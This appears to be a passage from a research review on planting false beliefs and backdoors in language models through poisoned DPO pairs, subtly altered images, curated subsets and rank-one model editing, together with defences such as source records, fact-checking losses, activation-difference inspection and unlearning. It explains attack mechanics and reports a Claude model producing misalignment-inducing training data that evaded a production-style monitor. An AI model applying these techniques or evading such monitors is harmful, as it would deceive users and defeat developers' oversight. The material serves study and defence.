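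Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied the cost of an attack mathematically. Their attacker adds pairs until training produces a model close to a chosen target. With no clean data in the way, the number of pairs needed for DPO is about

n ≈ 3.6 λ (d − s)²

Here d is the distance between the target model's weights and the reference model's, s is the greatest distance from the target that the attacker will accept, and λ is the strength of a penalty on moving the weights. For an attacker who needs to get very close to the target, doubling d roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Nika and colleagues also conclude that DPO's resistance relative to RLHF's increases as the target gets further away.

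This agrees with the earlier evidence that plausible falsehoods are easier to teach than absurd ones, but adds little to it. The result applies to a simplified model with a fixed set of features, in which the attacker can construct a pair with any feature difference the attack requires. The penalty also isn't part of ordinary DPO. Nika and colleagues added it to the loss, and if λ is zero, the formula sets no minimum number of poisoned pairs.

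### Correct labels and altered images

Correctly labelled preference data can still train a model to give false answers. In *DPOison-VL*, Jian and Yang (2026) attacked models that answer questions about pictures. One of their training pairs might contain a photograph of Joe Biden, a question about who he is, "Biden" as the chosen answer and "Trump" as the rejected one. Anybody checking the pair would approve it. But Jian and Yang have altered the photograph's pixels very slightly, and after training on enough such pairs, the model identifies ordinary photographs of Donald Trump as Biden.

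They compute the alterations from the model's gradients. First they work out which change in the weights would make the model favour "Biden" for photographs of Trump. Then they adjust the pixels of the Biden photographs until a DPO step on those pairs pushes the weights in nearly that direction. Finally, they keep the pairs that should have the largest effect. This requires the model's pre-DPO weights, which are public for many models.

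The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-2B gave the false answer on new, unaltered images. The poisoned pairs made up 2% of the data for the photographs and traffic lights, and 5% for the cars.

| Training data | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Random changes to the pixels | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Computed changes, correct labels | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
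| Unaltered images, swapped labels | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

The altered images worked about as well as swapped labels. The model's other answers stayed nearly as accurate. It still identified 86% of new photographs of Biden correctly, and its scores on two general visual question-answering tests stayed about the same.

The last row of the table may matter more for this subject than the attack itself, because it reports a direct test of counterfactual pairs hidden in a DPO dataset. Jian and Yang mixed photographs of Trump, with "Biden" as the chosen answer, with 50 times as many clean pairs. The model then gave the false answer for more than four in five new photographs. They included this row only as a comparison, and the model learnt to misread a face rather than to believe anything new about either man. Still, Hillel and colleagues' much weaker result with DPO shouldn't be taken as the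 upper limit of what a small share of false pairs can do.

### Whether clean data dilutes the harm

In *PoisonBench* and in Pathmanathan and colleagues' experiments, attacks grew stronger as the share of poisoned pairs rose. The datasets had a fixed size, however, so the number of poisoned pairs rose with the share. The results therefore seem to fit the common assumption that a large amount of clean data will make a few bad examples harmless, but they don't establish it. To test it, researchers would need to keep the number of poisoned pairs constant and change the amount of clean data.

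In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pre-trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger phrase preceded gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, all the models learnt to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

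The same held for fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues used SFT to teach Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, the number of poisoned examples largely determined the result, whether the model trained on 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. One reason could be that the clean data never contains the trigger, so no clean example contradicts the poisoned ones. However, continued pre-training on clean text after the poisoning slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

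Hillel and colleagues found a similar result for a false claim. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% with no poison. This was only slightly below the 80.7% when poisoned examples made up a tenth of the data. The test again used KTO and two options, and the model had been unsure of the right answer from the start.

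Other evidence suggests that the share of poisoned data matters. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, cite an earlier RLHF experiment by Rando and Tramèr, in which poisoning less than about 5% of the preference data failed to produce a backdoor that worked for harmful requests in general. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that mixing in clean data can weaken an attack that hides a model's attitude towards a person or thing in innocent-looking training text, but only if the developer has enough data they can trust to be clean. A developer who doesn't know which data is poisoned may not have enough.

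Clarke and colleagues also found cases where clean data makes a poison stronger. In one, they told Qwen3 8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model trained on them alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 number lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the new copy answered 72% of Michael's questions in German, and none from other users. Training for longer on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

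Their explanation is that the poisoned examples leave the model unable to tell what the hidden trait goes with. Every one of them contains both the task (continuing a list) and the name, and training finds it easier to connect the trait with the task. The clean examples contain the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula for the share of the trait that appears when the trigger is present:

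L = 1 / ( 1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c) )

n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q, between 0 and 1, is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c reflect how strongly training resists changing the model's response to the task and to the trigger. With Clarke and colleagues' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises this to 0.76. If the clean examples are unrelated, q is zero and it stays at 0.03.

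The results mostly fit this pattern. Either replacing the clean number lists with general instructions or removing the names reduced the German answers to zero. With 100,000 clean lists, the model needed about 500 poisoned examples before it learnt anything. In another test, the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its instructions in response to a prompt that asked it to. Mixing them with the model's own normal answers raised its rate of misaligned responses under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%. Clarke and colleagues used SFT, models with at most eight billion parameters, and traits such as a language or a persona, so nobody yet knows whether the effect occurs with DPO or with false facts.

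These findings conflict less if clean data is divided by subject. Clean pairs about cooking or programming contain nothing about where King was born, so adding more of them does little to counter false pairs about his birthplace. True pairs about his birthplace contradict the false ones directly, so the ratio between the two should matter. The formula for conflicting labels gives an idea of how much. With β at 0.1 and a model that starts out favouring Portland by 45 to one, false pairs have to make up about 59% of all pairs on that question before the ideal model switches to Boston. If an attacker contributed 100 false pairs, 69 true ones would be enough to keep Portland ahead.

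Real training stops well short of the ideal, so the exact number matters little. The larger problem is that a general preference dataset is unlikely to contain 69 pairs about one novelist's birthplace, and a developer can't add that many for every fact someone might attack. If the attacker had tied the false answer to a trigger, such as a particular user's name, the true pairs could also act like Clarke and colleagues' clean lists, keeping the model saying Portland to most people while teaching it more clearly when to say Boston.

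## Checking preference data and trained models

Instead of adding true pairs about every fact, a developer can look for the false pairs or for their effects on the model.

### Recording and limiting sources

The easiest precaution is to record who or what wrote each pair's answers, who or what labelled them, and whether anybody changed the label afterwards. If a later test finds that the model wrongly gives Boston as Stephen King's birthplace, the developer can use this record to look up the pairs about King, see whether they share a contributor, and check whatever else that contributor supplied. The record can't itself reveal that a pair is false.

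Recording the source of each preference pair can also reveal a pattern that isn't visible in any single pair, such as the pairing of a large model with a small one that made OLMo 3 more sycophantic. Limiting how much any one source contributes might have reduced that problem, since the full effect required many such pairs.

The same limit gives much less protection against a planted fact. If no source may supply more than 1% of a dataset of 260,000 pairs, one contributor can still add 2,600. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor in pre-training. Limiting how many pairs one source may supply about the same person would be stricter, though an attacker could get around it with several accounts.

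### Fact-checking the chosen answer

Fact-checking can catch a counterfactual pair wherever it came from. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, built this check into a method called factuality-aware DPO (F-DPO). It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o mini labels every answer in a public preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. Its instructions are strict, and even a vague or unverifiable answer counts as hallucinated.
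2. A language model rewrites some of the correct answers to include two or three subtle errors, which provides more pairs with a clear difference in truth.
3. A program finds the pairs whose chosen answer is hallucinated and whose rejected answer is factual, and swaps their labels. A pair that preferred Boston to Portland now prefers Portland to Boston.
4. The model trains on the resulting 45,000 pairs with a modified DPO loss.

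The modified loss is

L_F-DPO = −log σ( β(m − λ·Δh) )

Here m is the margin from the ordinary DPO loss. Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated, and 0 if the two answers have the same label. λ sets how much further the model has to separate a true answer from a false one, and it is 100 in the main experiments.

That is a very large value. With β at 0.1, a pair with one true and one false answer would start with a weight of 0.1 instead of 0.05, and the weight would halve only when the odds in favour of the true answer had grown by a factor of about 10^43. In practice, the weight stays near 0.1 throughout training. Razin and colleagues' findings on likelihood displacement suggest that this could also make some true answers less likely, but Chaduvula and colleagues do not report those probabilities.

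The table gives their hallucination rates, meaning the share of answers to held-out prompts that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.072 | 0.080 | 0.008 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.424 | 0.302 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.182 | 0.238 | 0.082 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.258 | 0.290 | 0.154 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.432 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.072 | 0.092 | 0.068 |
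| Gemma 2 2B | 0.098 | 0.142 | 0.116 |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models hallucinate more. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven, but it left Gemma 2 2B slightly worse than before training. The paper's claim that F-DPO consistently improves on the untrained models is therefore too strong.

Swapping the labels and changing the margin both contributed. On Qwen2.5-14B, swapping alone lowered the rate from 0.080 to 0.036, the new margin alone lowered it to 0.032, and the two together lowered it to 0.008. When only the margin is changed, the false answers are still marked as chosen, and Δh is −1 in those pairs. If the experimenters applied the formula unchanged, the margin for those pairs would become m + 100 and their weight would fall almost to zero. The new margin would then lower the rate by nearly removing the counterfactual pairs from training.

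F-DPO does nothing about pairs in which both answers are false, which make up 10,000 of the 45,000 pairs. A pair with Boston as the preferred answer and Chicago as the rejected one would therefore still push the model towards Boston. Chaduvula and colleagues argue for keeping such pairs because the model can learn other qualities from them, but removing these pairs raised the hallucination rate in three models and lowered it in two.

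The more serious limitation is that F-DPO needs a judge that labels answers accurately. GPT-4o mini can presumably identify King's real birthplace, but it could be wrong about an obscure or very recent subject, and the program would then turn a correct pair into a counterfactual one. Each answer also gets only one label, which is too coarse for a long biography with one wrong date.

GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so its mistakes could have inflated the improvement. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human judgements on a sample. However, in one printed example it gave 1 out of 10 to an answer that went along with a request to hide a divorce from lawyers, largely because the answer encouraged illegal conduct. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect caution instead of accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which doesn't depend on this judge, Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy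 at picking the one true answer rose from 0.500 to 0.585 with F-DPO and fell to 0.472 with ordinary DPO.

### Harm that no single pair contains

Even a perfect fact-checker would approve the altered photographs of Joe Biden, because their labels are correct. Other harmful training data contains no factual claims to check. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned and still get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, mostly by putting the bad behaviour into fiction and role-play. The test was deliberately one-sided and covered only one of Anthropic's several defences, but it shows that training data can pass a monitor and still do harm. In *Few-Shot Truly Benign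 DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (ICML 2026), Yoon, Jeung and colleagues found that even a few harmless-looking DPO pairs can weaken a model's safeguards.

Someone can also give a model a hidden trait just by choosing which genuine pairs to keep. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the experimenters scored each pair in an existing dataset by how much an instruction describing a trait would shift a teacher model towards the chosen answer. They kept 25,000 high-scoring pairs out of 740,000. DPO on these pairs increased the intended trait, sycophancy or misalignment, more than DPO on a random subset, although nobody had altered an answer or a label. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) applies the same kind of selection to public data such as Stack Exchange answers, with the instruction "You really love owls."

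Every pair in such a subset comes from a reputable source and could pass inspection. A good record would show only that somebody had discarded about 97% of the original dataset, though that might be reason enough to ask why. Checking the dataset as a whole is more likely to reveal the hidden trait. The same experimenters used a method called SALVE to search for prompts that express the trait a dataset conveys, and the prompts it found matched the hidden traits. It isn't clear that either the selection or SALVE would work for a single fact such as a birthplace, which affects fewer kinds of answer than a love of owls or a habit of flattery.

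A developer could also ask an AI system to read a dataset and predict how training on it would change a model. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) posed over 5,000 such questions, for example whether SFT on a particular dataset would make a particular model more deceptive. On a test where guessing would score 50%, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 48.8% and Claude Fable 5 scored 51.0%.

A more structured forecaster reached 69.7%. An AI agent samples 100 to 200 of the 1,000 examples and reports their flaws. Another model rates how coherently those flaws push towards bad behaviour. A simple statistical model then combines the ratings with how often that behaviour usually appears after fine-tuning and how prone the target model was to it beforehand. The ratings helped identify harmful examples that OpenAI's fine-tuning filter had missed. Removing the flagged examples from a real dataset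 usually made the trained models choose fewer misaligned answers in multiple-choice tests, but made little difference in open-ended conversations. Chen, Lee and colleagues studied only SFT, and their questions were about misconduct, not planted facts.

### Losses that tolerate wrong labels

Some wrong labels will survive any inspection. *PORT* (2026) cites estimates that 20% to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets are wrong, meaning that the worse answer was marked as better, whether or not it was false. DPO can tolerate many such errors if they are random. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) proves this for a simplified setting in which the model's representations clearly separate the two kinds of example. In that setting, a model trained on enough pairs ranks new pairs almost perfectly even when nearly half the training labels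 are wrong. Im and Li expect worse results if somebody chooses which labels to corrupt.

Several variants of DPO try to correct for wrong labels during training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives the formula for robust DPO, where ε is the share of labels that are the wrong way round:

L_robust = ( (1 − ε)·L(chosen, rejected) − ε·L(rejected, chosen) ) / (1 − 2ε)

L(chosen, rejected) is the ordinary DPO loss, and L(rejected, chosen) is the loss with the labels swapped. If the errors are random and the developer knows their rate, ε, the combined loss equals, on average, the ordinary loss on correct labels. At ε = 0.5, the labels contain no information and the denominator is zero.

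But the correction reinforces a falsehood if the data is consistent about it. It gives every pair more weight to offset mislabelled pairs that favour the opposite answer, but if all the pairs about King's birthplace favour Boston, no pairs favour the correct answer. With β and ε both at 0.1, a false pair has a weight of 0.0625 at the first step, compared with 0.05 in ordinary DPO.

Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability 1 − ε, so training has a stopping point. With the same settings, however, training reaches that point only when the odds of Boston against Portland have grown by a factor of 9^10, or about 3.5 billion. In the earlier example, a 45-fold increase was enough to make the two cities equally likely.

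Both methods assume a single error rate for the whole dataset, which *PLC-DPO* (2026) criticises. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) allows labels to be wrong more often in one direction than the other, to cover systematic corruption, but still requires both rates to be below one half. An attacker's pairs about King could all be wrong and hardly change the dataset's average error rate.

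Newer methods judge each pair separately. PLC-DPO estimates whether a label is correct, reversed or a tie. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each pair a reliability between 0 and 1. At 1 the pair counts as usual, at 0.5 it has no effect, and at 0 its label is treated as reversed. The method starts with an ordinary DPO run, lowers the reliability of pairs whose labels the resulting model contradicts, and trains again. The model's win rate did not fall as the share of deliberately flipped labels rose from 10% to 30%.

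Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on finding individual errors. Let d be the true difference in reward between two answers, and suppose that a label is equally likely to be right or reversed. Even somebody who knew d exactly would misjudge the label with a probability of at least

1 / (1 + e^|d|)

DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that a person prefers the answer with the lower reward is 1/(1 + e^d), where d is the difference in reward between the two answers. This chance is 12% if d is 2 and rises to 50% as d falls to 0, so a surprising label may be an honest one.

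This approach should work on scattered mistakes about King's birthplace, since correct pairs would contradict them. If Boston is the preferred answer in every pair, the first DPO run teaches the model to prefer Boston. Its preferences then match the labels, so every label keeps a reliability of 1. The model's original tendency to answer Portland doesn't help, because the DPO margin measures only how far the model has moved from the reference model.

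A developer could use that knowledge directly. Im and Li mention a method that looks for errors by comparing how unlikely the two answers are under the model. It would probably flag a pair that ranks Boston above Portland, but it might also flag a correct update, such as one that replaces France with Argentina as World Cup holder, so somebody would still have to check which answer was true.

Robust versions of DPO mainly address honest mistakes, and nobody appears to have tested them on repeated false claims about one subject. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), for example, used random errors and errors that favoured shorter answers. For a good biography with one wrong date, adjusting the weight of individual tokens, as *PORT* does, looks more suitable than rejecting the whole pair.

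### Asking the same questions before and after

A developer can ask the model the same factual questions before and after training and look for answers that have changed. Nobody needs to know the right answers in advance, because a person can look up the fact once an answer changes, for example from Portland to Boston. As in the tests of belief, it is sensible to ask about each fact in several ways.

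This check works only if the list includes the right question, and a developer with no reason to suspect a false belief about King's birthplace probably won't ask about it. Broad tests are a poor substitute. HaluEval may detect a general tendency to fabricate, but one false claim would barely change its score. The claim that Hillel and colleagues planted also had little effect on the results of a general knowledge test.

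In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to find an unknown change to a model by asking it questions. They collected 33 models with unusual fine-tuning, 20 of which had learnt false facts through synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). An AI agent based on GPT-5, given no hint about what had changed, could send up to 50 prompts to the original and fine-tuned versions of a model and compare the replies. It identified the general subject or purpose of the fine-tuning in 39% of cases and most of the details in 1%.

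### Traces in the model's activations

The same agent did much better when it could also see evidence from inside the models. Minder and colleagues obtained this evidence in four steps:

1. They ran 10,000 random web texts through both versions of the model and recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens.
2. They subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts, separately for each position.
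3. They inserted each average difference into a prompt designed to make the model translate it into words, and listed the most likely tokens.
4. They added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests.

One of the models had learnt false facts about baking cakes. The tokens included "Culinary" and the Korean word for "science", although the web texts had nothing to do with baking. When the experimenters added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started writing about a method for baking cakes.

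With this evidence and five prompts, the agent identified the general subject or purpose of the training in 91% of cases and most of the details in 30%. Without any prompts, the figures were 82% and 24%. The traces usually reveal the subject but not the false claim itself. For example, the agent could tell that the baking model had been trained on technical cooking instructions, but a person would still have to ask about oven temperatures to find the error. The method is therefore useful alongside factual tests, because people can use its results to decide which questions to ask.

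Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can reduce its loss by favouring cakes whatever the input. When they removed the difference from the activations, the fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training documents, and two of the three models they tested got better at predicting ordinary web text.

The method requires access to the internal activations of both the original and the fine-tuned model. Developers have this for their own models, and anyone has it when the weights of both models are public, but a customer who can only send prompts does not. The comparison model doesn't have to be the exact starting point of the fine-tuning. In ten tests with SDF models, the agent did about as well when the fine-tuned model was compared with the base model from before chat training.

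Mixing other data into the training set weakens the traces. They were much fainter with just one ordinary web text for every ten documents about the false facts. With equal numbers of each, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. The models still learnt the false facts, but less thoroughly, and this was especially true of the Llama model. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

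This is a serious limitation for preference data, because an attacker's pairs about King would make up a tiny part of a varied dataset and would probably leave too faint a trace to read. The method is better suited to inspecting a model fine-tuned on one subject. It is also untested on DPO, since none of the 33 models learnt its unusual behaviour that way. DPO could leave a weaker trace than SDF, because both answers in a pair would be about King and much of the signal from that shared subject might cancel out.

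### Restoring the original facts

If a check finds a false belief, the developer has to repair the model. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2025), in *RESTOR*, tested whether unlearning the corrupt data restores the model's original knowledge. They took 1,051 facts about 50 famous people, about 66% of which Llama 3 8B could give correctly, and had GPT-4 write 3,000 passages containing false versions, such as one that moved Nelson Mandela's birthplace to the United States. Oddly, further training on passages with only false facts lowered the model's accuracy by just 4 points, while adding true facts about unrelated subjects increased the drop to as much as 21 points.

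They then applied three unlearning methods, using the corrupt passages and some general web text but no correct information about the 50 people. The table shows the results for one of the stronger corruptions, which had reduced accuracy to 45.7%. The last three columns cover only the facts the model got wrong because of the corruption.

| Method | Accuracy after unlearning | True answer returned | Different wrong answer | False answer unchanged |
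|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 63.4% | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL divergence | 42.0% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

The KL method pushes the model's predictions on the corrupt passages away from its earlier predictions. All three methods removed most of the false answers, but only negative preference optimisation (NPO) usually restored the true ones. Gradient ascent and the KL method also erased a good deal of knowledge that had survived the corruption. Gradient ascent erased 32% of the facts the corrupted model still got right, compared with under 4% for NPO.

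Nobody had retrained the model on the true facts, so they must still have been in its weights, which agrees with what Deeb and Roger found about unlearning. Facts the model had originally known well, such as a person's citizenship, were more likely to return than facts about causes of death or awards. King's birthplace was probably also a fact the model had known well.

Repair failed when the corruption was less specific. In another experiment, Rezaei and colleagues replaced common names in Wikipedia passages with those of five of the famous people, so a passage about somebody called John might now appear to be about Mandela. Accuracy on the five people fell from 67% to 31%, and it remained between 28% and 32% after unlearning with every method. Biographies that contradict one another, like those in the RWKU experiment, may cause damage more like this.

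NPO may not work as well after DPO. The corrupt passages in *RESTOR* made false answers more likely but never directly trained the model against the true ones, whereas a counterfactual pair does both. If a developer used NPO to make the false answer "Boston" less likely, the true answer "Portland" might stay suppressed, and the model might answer "Chicago" instead.

A developer who has found the counterfactual pairs can also swap the labels and train again. Each pair contains the true answer as well as the false one, so this would push the model back towards Portland. It would be safer to return to the copy of the model saved before preference training and repeat that stage without the bad pairs, which takes far less compute than repeating pre-training. Either repair requires knowing which pairs to swap or remove, and a record of sources makes those pairs much easier to find.

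## Protective uses, misuse and disclosure

A developer might deliberately give a model a false belief to keep dangerous knowledge from people who would misuse it, but someone else might do so to deceive the model's users.

### False answers to dangerous questions

Training a model to refuse when someone asks how to make a poison leaves its knowledge of the subject accurate, and users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round refusals. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, tried adding a second barrier by teaching a model false information about the dangerous subject, so that even a successful jailbreak would produce instructions that don't work.

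The experimenters used an early version of synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), not DPO, on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The false documents covered making ricin, making methamphetamine, making a Molotov cocktail and breaking into a laboratory of the highest biosafety level. When asked for help with these, the trained models still refused at first. After a jailbreak prompt containing 400 examples, they answered, but almost always with the false information. One sample answer describes a Molotov cocktail made with orange juice, baking soda and crushed mint leaves.

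Another jailbreak searched automatically for text that would make the model comply. It failed on the original model within 250 steps but succeeded on the trained ones, which gave the false information every time. The training had apparently made the models less likely to refuse. The score on HarmBench, a test of how models handle harmful requests, also worsened from 0.96 to 0.90. Wang, Griffin and colleagues describe the safety profile as roughly unchanged. That seems generous, because the false answers protect only the four chosen subjects, and a model that refuses less readily still has accurate knowledge of all the others.

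The main argument for using this method in a deployed model is that it doesn't depend on stopping every jailbreak. It also did little visible damage to the models' other abilities, since those that had been taught false methods for making ricin and methamphetamine scored no lower on college chemistry.

However, an attacker could compare the answer with other sources, and the mint leaves would make most people suspicious. A toxicologist with an honest reason to ask about the same substance might also get a false answer without knowing it. Early checks by Wang, Griffin and colleagues suggested that answers on harmless related subjects stay reliable, but they say this needs more work.

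The true information may also still be in the weights, as it was with the unlearning methods that Deeb and Roger tested. Nobody ran their retraining test on the Haiku models. The risk that someone could recover the information this way is small for a hosted model that outsiders can't retrain, but serious for a model with public weights. A developer training a new model could instead filter dangerous documents out of the pre-training data, which plants no falsehoods but needs a very accurate filter.

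DPO looks less suitable than SDF for this purpose. Each counterfactual pair needs the true answer as its rejected response, so the developer would have to compile accurate instructions for making ricin. DPO on false biographies also badly damaged neighbouring facts, which here would be ordinary chemistry and biology. It might still suppress the true answer more thoroughly, because the rejected answers were mainly responsible for displacing the truth in AltPO. Nobody seems to have tried it on hazardous knowledge.

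Researchers also plant false beliefs in order to study misaligned models and to set traps that might expose them.

### Republishing an altered open-weight model

Anyone can download an open-weight model, change what it says about one subject and upload the result. In 2023 the company Mithril Security did this openly as a demonstration. Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* how they altered GPT-J-6B, a model from the research group EleutherAI, to say that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, under the misspelt name "EleuterAI".

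Their method was rank-one model editing (ROME), which treats one layer of the model as a kind of lookup table. A vector k stands for the subject, and multiplying it by the layer's weight matrix W gives a vector that carries what the model knows about that subject. The editor works out a vector v that would produce the false answer, then replaces W with

W_new = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ

where u is scaled so that uᵀk = 1. Multiplying W_new by k now gives exactly v. The editor chooses u so that the results for other subjects change as little as possible. All this needs only one statement of the false fact.

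The altered model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. Huynh and Hardouin present this as evidence that benchmarks can't catch such edits, but a test of toxic language shouldn't be expected to reveal a mistake about the moon landing. They also had a product to sell, a cryptographic proof of how a model was trained.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, measured such attacks more systematically on five models. They compared ROME, SFT on a single layer, and putting the false claim in the prompt. Some of the false claims were everyday ones, such as that vaccines contain microchips, and others were specialist, such as one about bone cells. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the false claim for Llama 3 8B. "Implications" here are mostly easy ones, such as asking about immunisations instead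 of vaccines.

| Method | Everyday claim, asked directly | Everyday claim, implications | Specialist claim, asked directly | Specialist claim, implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 90 | 72 | 52 | 29 |
| SFT on one layer | 88 | 86 | 67 | 62 |
| Prompt | 76 | 66 | 60 | 33 |

On the other four models, the prompt worked best for both kinds of direct question. SFT's results varied widely, reaching 78% on everyday claims for one model and 29% for another.

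A single ROME edit lowered Llama 3's score on a test of general questions from 35.8 to 35.2, and edits that corrected real errors changed the scores by similar amounts. Chen, Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary users would struggle to tell a malicious edit from a helpful one. Their evidence supports this for broad benchmarks, but Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured locality directly in *EditRisk-Bench* and found that ROME scored only 41.7% on Llama 3 8B, although 99.1% of its edits succeeded. They also describe malicious edits as hard to detect because general ability survives. A locality score that low suggests that someone who compared the edited model with the original, question by question, would notice a change.

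Medicine is an obvious target. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, used a rank-one edit to plant 1,025 false biomedical facts, changing about 1.1% of a model's weights. The false completions became much more probable, even when prompts were paraphrased, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. In a separate test, they altered Llama 3 8B with false statements linked to questions from the US medical licensing exam, and 36% of its answers changed, though not necessarily to the planted falsehoods. Their edit was better than fine-tuning at planting false facts and leaving other facts unchanged.

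*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) argues that knowledge editing is a serious safety risk. It rates model developers as hard to fool with an altered model, people who run downloaded models as more vulnerable, and people who only read the output as the most vulnerable. A journalist might pick a model advertised as good at summarising news, and readers would not know which model had helped with the article, let alone where it came from. Users who spot a false answer will probably put it down to ordinary AI error.

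How tampering can be detected depends on what the publisher says about the model. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, comparing its files with the original reveals any change. If the publisher says it has been fine-tuned, the weights are expected to differ, and Hugging Face did not check such descriptions when Youssef and colleagues wrote. Rerunning the training isn't a practical check either, because it is expensive and randomness in hardware and software changes the resulting weights.

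People with a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning can look for traces of the training in its activations, as Minder and colleagues did. Classifiers can also distinguish facts edited by methods like ROME from unedited ones, but they need examples of edits to learn from. The LessWrong post *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports that training on falsehoods made truth harder to read from a model's activations with a linear probe, which may be another sign. The post compared false with neutral training data, so the result is some evidence that falsity itself has this effect.

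### Customers of fine-tuning services

Some companies let customers fine-tune a model without giving them access to its weights. Each customer can change only their own copy, so a false belief trained into it would reach only the users of that customer's product. Those users may trust the answers because they recognise the name of the underlying model.

Such training can evidently plant false facts. Wang, Griffin and colleagues repeated their experiments on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, whose weights aren't public, again using documents and SFT. A customer could use DPO only if the service accepts preference pairs, but could otherwise use SFT on the false answers.

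The provider can inspect the training file, whereas the host of a republished model usually can't. But a filter for dangerous content is unlikely to flag a few hundred questions about Stephen King's childhood. The provider could also fact-check the file, but many legitimate customers train models on fiction, imaginary products or private facts that no fact-checker can confirm. Users of the product could ask the provider's standard model the same question, though they might not think to do so.

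### Suppliers of training data

A data supplier does not control the training but can reach everyone who uses the finished model. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested how much a planted claim matters. They continued the pre-training of eight models on text that gave false capitals, such as Berlin for France, and trained matching models on the true ones. After training on 1,000 false statements per country, models preferred the false capital to the true one on 95.8% to 100% of direct questions.

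Tian and Rizoiu then tested whether the falsehood affected decisions:

1. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one.
2. The model, which can't see the board, answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the capital is one of four named cities.
3. A fixed rule picks the city that best fits the seven answers.

The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often with falsely trained models than with truthfully trained ones. Part of the reason is that the rule corrects errors. Four of the seven questions have different answers for the two capitals, and the rule normally picks the false one only if at least three of those four answers fit it. The answers had also shifted less than direct questioning suggested. On one of the four questions, the smallest model gave the answer that fits the false capital 42.4% of the time, compared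 with 27% to 29% for truthfully trained versions.

Training a model to repeat propaganda may therefore affect its decisions less than its answers suggest. But a model's decisions can also change while its answers stay correct, which makes the change harder to detect. When trained on half as many false statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but those cases produced 26 of the 63 boards on which its pick changed from the true capital to the false one. A check that asked only for the capital would have passed those 15 cases. Training on the truth afterwards restored the correct answers but not the decisions.

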